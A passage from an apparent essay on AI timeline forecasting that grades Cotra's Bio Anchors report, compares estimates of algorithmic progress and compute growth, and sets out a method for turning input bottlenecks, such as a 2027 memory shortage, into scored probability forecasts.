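| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
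| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% of her probability for the possibility that every anchor was too low. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

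On the supply side, she expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025. After that, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She also expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years. Each year, spending would therefore grow by a factor of 1.41, compute per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.3, which together would multiply effective compute by about 2.4.

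GPT-3 used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the middle of Cotra's range was roughly twelve orders of magnitude away. At 2.4-fold growth per year, covering that distance takes 31 years, which gives 2051. Her full model put the even-odds date at 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The close match is partly luck, because the full model also included the faster start and several ceilings on later growth.

### What the report cards found

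Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method in 2023 with a model of the economy in which AI gradually takes over AI research. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) then replaced Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch measured growth of about 12-fold a year.

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used these comparisons to explain what went wrong with Bio Anchors. Cotra had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by 200%, which helped raise the measured growth of effective compute to 10.7-fold.

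Alexander also wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected overall growth of 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years, compared with 12 years at the measured rate. But 3.6 is the measured growth rate of physical compute alone. Cotra's own inputs give overall growth of 2.4-fold a year, so her model was further off than he suggested. The next table shows how many years the twelve orders of magnitude take under each combination of her assumptions and the measurements.

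| | Physical compute as she expected (1.9×) | Physical compute as measured (3.6×) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency as she expected (1.3×) | 31 years | 18 years |
| Efficiency as measured (3.0×) | 16 years | 12 years |

The larger error was in algorithmic progress, but it explains only a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Alexander praises Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices, and they deserve it for the years up to 2025. She expected the largest run of that year to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which gives $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$. But she wrongly expected spending growth to slow to 1.4-fold a year after that. So far, spending has at least doubled each year.

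Crox's second change is harder to check. He guessed that the models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute it would take to do all of them. This lowered the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ effective FLOP. Davidson's model had put full automation of the economy around 2040. The new growth rates alone moved that to late 2034, the new requirement alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. Crox then added slowdowns and a range of assumptions, and settled on an average of 2030.

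His aggressive scenario had AI able to do every task by the end of 2026. That scenario is wrong, because only a few weeks remain and models were still failing in November at ordinary office work that Epoch AI gave them. His central scenario had developers training the models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, but a gigawatt site already costs $38 billion. He was correcting earlier forecasts that underestimated investment, but his own estimate was also too low.

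Events have already refuted the growth rates assumed in Bio Anchors, but the date it forecast is still in the future. Alexander calls a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, though he is comparing it with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

### Why one image benchmark misled her

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

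She then lowered this figure, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot yet measure their progress towards transformative AI. The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The adjustment caused less of the error than the study did. With 1.7-fold progress and her other inputs unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would still have taken 24 years, twice as long as at the measured rates.

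The study measured progress towards a level that AI had reached in 2012. Researchers had already made the easy improvements at that level, and later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on harder tasks. A fixed old target also misses the larger gains from methods that help more as models grow. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives an example from language models. The transformer, the design behind today's models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Extending that trend to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, though this extrapolates very far from small experiments.

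Better training data is another likely source of the difference. Hernandez and Brown's classifiers all learned from the same collection of photographs, so they couldn't measure the effect of improvements in data. Language model developers have moved from training on raw web pages to filtered, rewritten and purpose-made text, and Ho thinks this accounts for most of the measured progress. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, use fairly similar algorithms. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient.

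### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra had one good study to work from. There are now several, and their estimates differ from one another by more than hers was off. This table assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | 1.3× | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7× | 15 |
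| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | 12 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (2× to 50×) | 9 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 8 |

The ranges are wide because developers seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend on them. Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, compute efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

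Some of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure catch-up. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* is about how quickly later models match a level that others have already reached. A developer can do that cheaply through distillation, but distillation doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level, which is what a timeline depends on.

A forecaster who raises their estimate of the rate of progress has to reconsider their other assumptions too. If Ho's best guess for the rate had held since GPT-3, developers would have covered about ten of Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude by now, and would cover the rest by early 2028. If transformative AI doesn't arrive around then, either the rate was lower than Ho's guess or the requirement was higher than Cotra's. Forecasters who overestimate both the rate and the requirement can miss the errors for years,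 because the resulting date still looks reasonable.

### Which criticisms held up

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, but Moore's law has mattered little so far. He made the most useful criticism of the report almost in passing, when he pointed out that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had said she spent the least time on that part.

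Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. His objection has held up well. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and most of the uncertainty in its forecast came from the anchors. A range of 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic progress would have spread the predicted dates much more widely.

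Many critics attacked the anchors, especially the one for evolution. Cotra had assumed about $10^{21}$ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that a method that produces such a number shouldn't be trusted for the other anchors either. But the anchors are a weak explanation for the late date, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The choice of anchor also matters less when growth is fast. Going from the medium horizon to the long one adds 6.5 years at 2.4-fold growth and 2.5 years at 10.7-fold growth.

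The same essay explains why rough estimates often work. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. The main errors in Bio Anchors were all in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. Errors in growth rates also compound. Cotra's figure for efficiency was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, which becomes a factor of more than 4,000 after a decade.

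Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that the approach didn't depend on modern deep learning and allowed for changes of paradigm. On current evidence, Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but his reason is harder to judge.

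Alexander treats reasoning models as a small bend in a smooth trend. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that they are just what Yudkowsky had in mind, because GPT-5 probably used at most ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the last. The initial gain favours Alexander, since the first reasoning models were worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining, or one order of magnitude out of twelve. But scores on Epoch AI's capability index have since risen more than twice as fast as before, and if that lasts, it will matter far more than the initial gain.

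People may also choose their conclusions before their inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took predictions of compute prices and spending from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and put them into Cotra's model. The model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster said 3.75% when asked directly. The superforecasters may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but their views on compute didn't determine their timelines.

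### METR's time horizon as an anchor

Newer timeline models use measurements of AI instead of the brain comparisons Cotra used. The most popular measurement is METR's time horizon, which covers software tasks and doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers, the AI Futures Project used the time horizon to set how much effective compute that would require (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026).

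This ties the forecast to something observable, but small changes in the trend shift the predicted date a lot. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes about 4.4 doublings, which is 2.6 years if each doubling takes seven months and 1.5 years if each takes four. According to FutureSearch, which worked on an earlier version of the forecast, the horizon was doubling every four months by April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after moving later during 2025.

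Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast of a compute slowdown on METR's time-horizon trend. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and they estimated the ratio from OpenAI's history between 2018 and 2025. They assumed that after 2030, when the company's spending plans end, compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate, that its price would keep falling as before, and that AI wouldn't start to speed up its own development.

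Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. That is why the delay for month-long tasks was four years at 50% reliability but seven years at 80%. For example, if the doubling time goes from seven months to 14 at the start of 2029, a milestone three doublings away at that point slips by 21 months, and one six doublings away slips by 42.

When Whitfill and colleagues let human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress in their model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they allowed for diminishing returns to training compute, for which their data give weak evidence, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. The forecast therefore depends much more on the returns to training compute than on whether human researchers contribute.

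The acceleration in 2026 is already some evidence against the rule. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four should have required compute growth to rise from about fivefold a year to about 17-fold, and it did not rise nearly that much. Reasoning models may have given a temporary boost that the rule was not meant to cover, but in that case a similar boost could offset a future slowdown.

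### A limit on the length of training runs

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and lasts $L$ years. A longer run does more work, but its developer has to commit to older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate $k$, the effective compute is proportional to $L e^{-kL}$, which is highest at

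$$L = \frac{1}{k}$$

With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35-fold, the combined growth rate is $k = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$ per year. The best length for a training run is $1/k$, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, training runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

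This limit also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is poorly known. If Ho's guess of tenfold is right, the best run length is under five months, and some developers may have passed it already. In practice the penalty is smaller than the formula implies, because a developer can add new chips or adopt some improvements during a run.

Epoch AI says that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, that growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year at today's rates, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. In the timeline formula, dividing the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute by 1.4 adds about two months to the time each order of magnitude takes, a modest slowdown.

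### Slower compute growth after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes a much stronger prediction. He compared the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026, and found that the computing power of a leading training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth came from higher spending, with a system costing $4–5 billion in 2024 and a projected $22–28 billion in 2026. If that trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought couldn't happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

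Once spending stops growing, training systems become more powerful only through better chips, which improve about 1.4-fold a year. On these figures, the systems become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

One reader of the post expected a milder slowdown, to 1.56-fold growth a year, because factories would keep producing more chips even without a rush of new investment. That would cut the 22 years to about 17. Lower profit margins for chip makers could save nearly three years, but only once. Another reader expected a delay before the slowdown became noticeable, because developers need time to learn to use the compute they have. If compute growth slowed by 2029, AI progress would be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

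Staying on Nesov's trend would require a system equal to about 15 million H100 chips in 2028. Meta's Hyperion site, due in January of that year, should have about a quarter of that. A company could combine several sites or build a bigger one later in the year, but if neither is under way by the end of 2027, the slowdown will have come earlier than he expected. His exception for commercial success also has to be defined, because AI companies' spending has already passed levels that once looked impossible.

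None of these forecasts is due yet. The next table gives a test for each one. Epoch AI provided its own range and date, but the other thresholds are suggestions because the forecasters didn't set any.

| Forecast | Confirmed if | Refuted if | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues: horizons grow in proportion to compute | The horizon's doubling time roughly doubles after compute growth halves | The doubling time is unchanged two years after compute growth halves | End of 2030, if OpenAI's plans hold |
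| Epoch AI: useful training time reaches a limit | The longest leading runs level off at 6 to 14 months | Leading runs keep getting longer and pass 14 months | September 2029 |
| Nesov: compute growth falls sharply once funding levels off | The largest training systems grow less than twofold a year for two years | They still grow more than threefold a year in 2030 | End of 2031 |

A single slowdown around 2028 could seem to confirm several of these forecasts, along with the earlier one about construction times. To tell them apart, graders will need separate figures for the length of training runs, the number of chips and the money spent. If spending stays flat while finished sites are available, that would support Nesov's forecast, whereas rising spending on unfinished sites would suggest that slow construction was the cause. The limit on training time will probably be the hardest to check,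 because companies publish little about how long their runs last.

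## Making and calibrating a bottleneck forecast

Enough forecasts have come due to compare them side by side. As in the earlier tables, a dash means the forecast made no claim about capability. Hinton, Brockman and METR forecast that no limit would bind, so a limit marked "real" counts against them.

| Forecaster | Made | Limit | Due | Input grade | Output grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulf and McKee | 1995 | Memory falls ever further behind processors | No date | Real | – |
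| Hinton | 2016 | None: deep learning beats radiologists | 2021 | Real | – |
| Carey | 2018 | Money for tenfold yearly growth in compute | 2022–2028 | Real, though not for lack of money | – |
| Brockman | 2018 | None: the same growth continues | 2023 | Real | – |
| Garfinkel | 2019 | Money for compute | "Pretty soon" | Real | Circumvented |
| Pesenti | 2019 | No run will cost $100 million | No date | Delayed | – |
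| Thompson and colleagues | 2020 | Affordable compute | No date | Delayed | Delayed |
| Lohn and Musser | 2022 | Money and chips | 2024 | Real | Circumvented |
| Marcus | 2022 | Returns to deep learning | 2022 | Delayed | Circumvented |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 2022 | High-quality text | Before 2026 | Circumvented | – |
| LeCun | 2023 | Errors in long answers | 2028 | Circumvented | Circumvented |
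| Gholami and colleagues | 2024 | Memory | "Soon" | Real | Circumvented |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 2024 | All usable public text | 2026–2032 | Not yet due | – |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | American electricity | 2030 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 2024 | Data movement between chips | About 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Sutskever | 2024 | New text | 2024 | Delayed | – |
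| Epoch AI | 2025 | Construction time | About 2035 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Nesov | 2025 | Funding for larger systems | After 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Patel | 2025 | Learning on the job | 2032 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Ord | 2025 | Cheap gains from reinforcement learning | A jump or two after GPT-5 | Unknown | Delayed or circumvented |
| METR | 2026 | None in the next 12 months | Late 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

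None of the seven rows with a verdict on output is rated "real." The forecasters did better on inputs, where five of the 11 forecasts of a limit with a clear verdict were right. Both optimists whose forecast dates have passed were wrong.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. If each of the seven output forecasts had a one-in-three chance of coming true, all seven would fail about 6% of the time. The forecasts also weren't independent, because most failed for the same few reasons, such as rising budgets and the arrival of reasoning models.

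The rows aren't a random sample, partly because forecasts with near dates come due first, so the graded ones overrepresent people who expected a limit soon. Well-known forecasts are also easier to find. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, saw the same problem in a collection of 65 published predictions of human-level AI. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in such a collection.

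### Shortages forecast outside AI

Other fields have longer records of predicted bottlenecks. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association that the world's bread-eaters would soon run short of wheat. *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917) reprints the address with his figures. He expected bread-eaters to need 3,357 million bushels in 1931, when all the suitable land would yield 3,340 million. The predicted shortfall was half a percent of demand, so a 1% error in either total could have tripled it or turned it into a surplus.

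More fertiliser could close the gap, but Crookes calculated that this would take 12 million tons of sodium nitrate a year. The deposits in Chile might last fifty years at the existing rate of about a million tons a year, but only about four years at 12 million. He therefore urged chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. By 1917 they were doing so commercially. Norway used electricity, and Germany, which the British blockade had cut off from Chile, made synthetic ammonia.

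*Science and Food Supply* (1930) notes that two leading agricultural scientists hadn't shared Crookes's anxiety. Armstrong called him a romancer in *Future Food Supply*, a newspaper article from the same year. That is a little unfair, because Crookes had named the substitute himself and described his address as a warning. The nitrate bottleneck is classified here as "circumvented".

The predicted limit on American oil production held for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that production would peak in 1965 if the country's wells eventually produced 150 billion barrels, and in 1970 if they produced 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970 and fell for 38 years. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) describes how new technology then reversed the decline. Production passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

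Deming concludes that Hubbert was wrong and his critics were right. Hubbert had assumed a single peak, although production in Illinois had already peaked twice, the second time about four times higher, after explorers began using seismographs. American output in 2000 was also 2.3 times what his curve implied, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. But he got the date of the peak right, and production didn't pass that peak until 2018, 48 years later. Until then, people who had dismissed his forecast because engineers always find more oil were wrong.

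Official forecasters expected limits on solar power that didn't exist. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave costs at 77% of their original level, while the actual rate leaves them at 20%. Many energy models also assumed a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

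Forecasts of solar construction were just as far off. In early 2016 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would add about 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts in 2025. Yet a study of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine also covered, found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate. The agency forecast this large, slow-moving total much better than it forecast solar, a small part of the total that was growing very fast.

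Solar is unusual, however. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. The cost of carbon capture hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. So a forecaster will get conflicting base rates from different groups of technologies.

An input's own history is a better guide to its future than the average across all inputs. Way and colleagues extend each technology's own trend and set the margin of error by how much that trend has varied. In tests on about 50 technologies, using only the data available at each past date, the margins were about right for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. This approach would treat the price of AI computing like that of solar panels, and grid connections, which haven't become quicker, like carbon capture.

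### Whether walls always fall

Some people conclude from AI's record that bottlenecks are always overcome. Anyone who had applied this simpler rule to AI capability since 2018 would have beaten most of the forecasters in the table.

But the record so far would look the same if a limit were going to bind next year. Suppose a quantity $x$ grows towards a ceiling $K$ along an S-shaped curve. Its growth rate is

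$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than at the start, which nobody could detect in noisy data. At 50% of the ceiling it is half as fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year and has a ceiling of this kind, it goes from the first point to the second in $\ln 99 / \ln 5$, or about 2.9 years. Someone who watches only the trend would therefore get less than three years' warning.

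The rule is also false for many inputs. Growth in clock speed, on-chip memory density and training compute has slowed or nearly stopped. AI developers got around these limits, but others often couldn't. Phone makers, for example, could not avoid the memory shortage of 2026.

Several of the workarounds can bring little further gain, such as using numbers with fewer bits, buying a larger share of the world's chips and outbidding phone makers for memory. Developers escaped many past bottlenecks partly by using up options like these.

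The rule also doesn't give a date for when a limit will be overcome. Researchers took 17 years to get past the limits of the perceptron, and for anyone planning five years ahead, a limit that lasts 17 years might as well be permanent. A more defensible rule is that limits usually take longer to slow AI than forecasters expect. That justifies starting with a low probability that a limit will slow AI by the forecast date, which a forecaster should then adjust for the particular input.

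### From a shortage to a probability

The following procedure turns a worry about an input into a forecast that someone can score:

1. Name the quantity, its unit, the date and the organisation that will publish the figure.
2. Separate the stock from the rate of supply. Chilean nitrate was a stock that farmers used up, so its life depended on how fast they used it. Memory is limited by the rate at which factories produce it. Text is a stock that training doesn't use up, so developers run short when their training sets grow as large as the stock.
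3. List the substitutes and how long each takes to arrive, and cross out those that will come too late.
4. Estimate the probability that the input runs short, that no adequate substitute arrives in time, and that capability visibly slows as a result.
5. Multiply these probabilities.
6. Add an allowance for limits that nobody has listed.

In symbols, the multiplication is

$$P(\text{slowdown}) = P(S) \times P(N \mid S) \times P(V \mid S, N)$$

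where $S$ is scarcity, $N$ is the lack of an adequate substitute, $V$ is a visible effect and the vertical bar means "given". Each probability has to assume that the earlier events have happened. Forecasters who forget this usually end up with too small a product, because a shortage that has defeated every substitute is much more likely to slow progress than an ordinary shortage is.

### A worked example: memory in 2027

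Take the claim that a shortage of memory will slow AI progress in 2027. To make it testable, a forecaster could define its parts like this:

- **Scarcity:** DRAM still costs at least $1.50 a gigabit in the last quarter of 2027, according to Counterpoint Research. It costs about $2 now, several times its price before the shortage.
- **No adequate substitute:** the world's capacity to run AI agents, as Epoch AI measures it, grows less than twofold during 2027. Its last estimate was 4.6-fold in a year.
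- **Visible effect:** the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by less than 7 points during 2027, half the recent trend. Both scores should come from the same edition of the index.

The substitutes differ in how soon they can help and how much room they have left.

| Substitute | Time needed | Room left in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbidding phone and PC makers | Months | Less than a doubling, if AI already takes over half of all DRAM |
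| Fewer bits for weights and caches | Months | Some, but going below 4 bits is hard |
| Caches on solid-state disks | Months | Some |
| Models that need less memory | Months to years | Unknown |
| New memory factories | Until late 2027 or 2028 | Almost none |

The probabilities that follow are illustrative. Scarcity might get 80%, since most of the published forecasts have the shortage lasting into 2028 or beyond. A lack of adequate substitutes might get 20%. Capacity growth would have to fall by more than half, and several substitutes take only months, but some of them have little room left. A visible effect might then get 35%, because companies could protect the development of their best models by raising prices or limiting how much customers use. The product is

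$$0.80 \times 0.20 \times 0.35 \approx 0.06$$

or about 6%. This figure is very sensitive to the inputs. With 70%, 10% and 20% it would be 1.4%, and with 90%, 40% and 60% it would be about 22%. The probability for substitutes accounts for half of that difference on a logarithmic scale, so it deserves the most research.

Capability could also slow for some other reason. Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how often that happens. The best score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, and there is no agreed explanation. One slow year in less than four suggests a rate of about one in four. A forecaster might choose 15%, because those early scores are uncertain. If the causes are independent, the chance of a slow 2027 for any reason is

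$$1 - (1 - 0.06)(1 - 0.15) \approx 0.20$$

More than two thirds of that 20% comes from causes other than memory, so a forecaster who studied only the memory market, however carefully, could miss most of the risk.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Some organisations now convert the score into a percentage, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. On that scale, always saying 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

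This is how three forecasters would score on the claim that the index rises by less than 7 points in 2027.

| Probability of a slow year | Score if the year is slow | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% ("walls always fall") | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 20% (the worked example) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 80% ("AI is hitting a wall") | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If progress doesn't slow, the person who said 1% gets the best score. Suppose all three repeat their forecasts for five years, and one of those years is slow. The average scores are 0.20 for the person who said 1%, 0.16 for the one who said 20% and 0.52 for the one who said 80%. The person who said 1% had the best score in four of the five years but has a worse average than the one who said 20%.

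The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ will on average score worse by $(p-q)^2$ than one who says $q$, so exaggerating never improves the expected score. But good forecasts of unlikely events get nearly the same score on average. If the true chance of a slowdown caused by memory is 2%, saying 6% worsens the expected score by only 0.0016, a difference that would take a very large number of similar forecasts to detect.

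It is therefore better to score each link separately every year. The 80% forecast for scarcity scores 0.04 if memory is still expensive and 0.64 if it isn't, whatever happens to AI. Over many forecasts, a grader can then check calibration, or whether events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. The grader might find that a forecaster predicts shortages well but underestimates substitutes.

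### How accurate forecasters have been

Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate how bad the early AI forecasts were. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were, so we can't measure their calibration.

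There was still a lot of overconfidence, and at least one critic recognized it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time wouldn't lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser finds him largely right, for roughly the right reasons, which makes this a successful forecast of a bottleneck. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with 1960s methods. Taken literally, that claim also covers every future program, which makes it much easier to refute.

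Recent forecasts are easier to score because they include numbers. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
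| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, except for one large miss on computer security. The worst underestimate was for revenue. Many respondents assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Carey and Pesenti had also underestimated how much money would be available when forecasting years ahead. These forecasters made the same kind of mistake over a single year, even though half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

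They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings went up. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

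Forecasters who expected very fast progress have made errors too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the actual figure was 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at between 0.66 and 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on the version of the forecast.

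Experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress. In a 2022 tournament, 169 of them answered 172 questions about risks to humanity, 38 of which have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The Brier scores on this question are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

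The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected. So they didn't underestimate technology in general, and adding a fixed amount of optimism to every forecast wouldn't have fixed their mistakes about AI.

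On average, individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Energy forecasters have a similar record. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that models based on past data predicted 2019 costs better than experts had. Both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology, and the experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'.

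This suggests starting a bottleneck forecast with the trend and asking several people to estimate each probability separately, using wide ranges. The forecaster then needs a specific reason to depart from the trend, such as a factory that can't open before a given date.

Even forecasters who know this record have kept underestimating AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, describes predictions about software engineering made in January 2026 that looked much too conservative a month later. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction, made with 80% confidence, that AI wouldn't play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. By June a Claude model had finished such a game in about 50 hours, so the prediction seems to have failed. That would give it a Brier score of 0.64.

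Another forecast can soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

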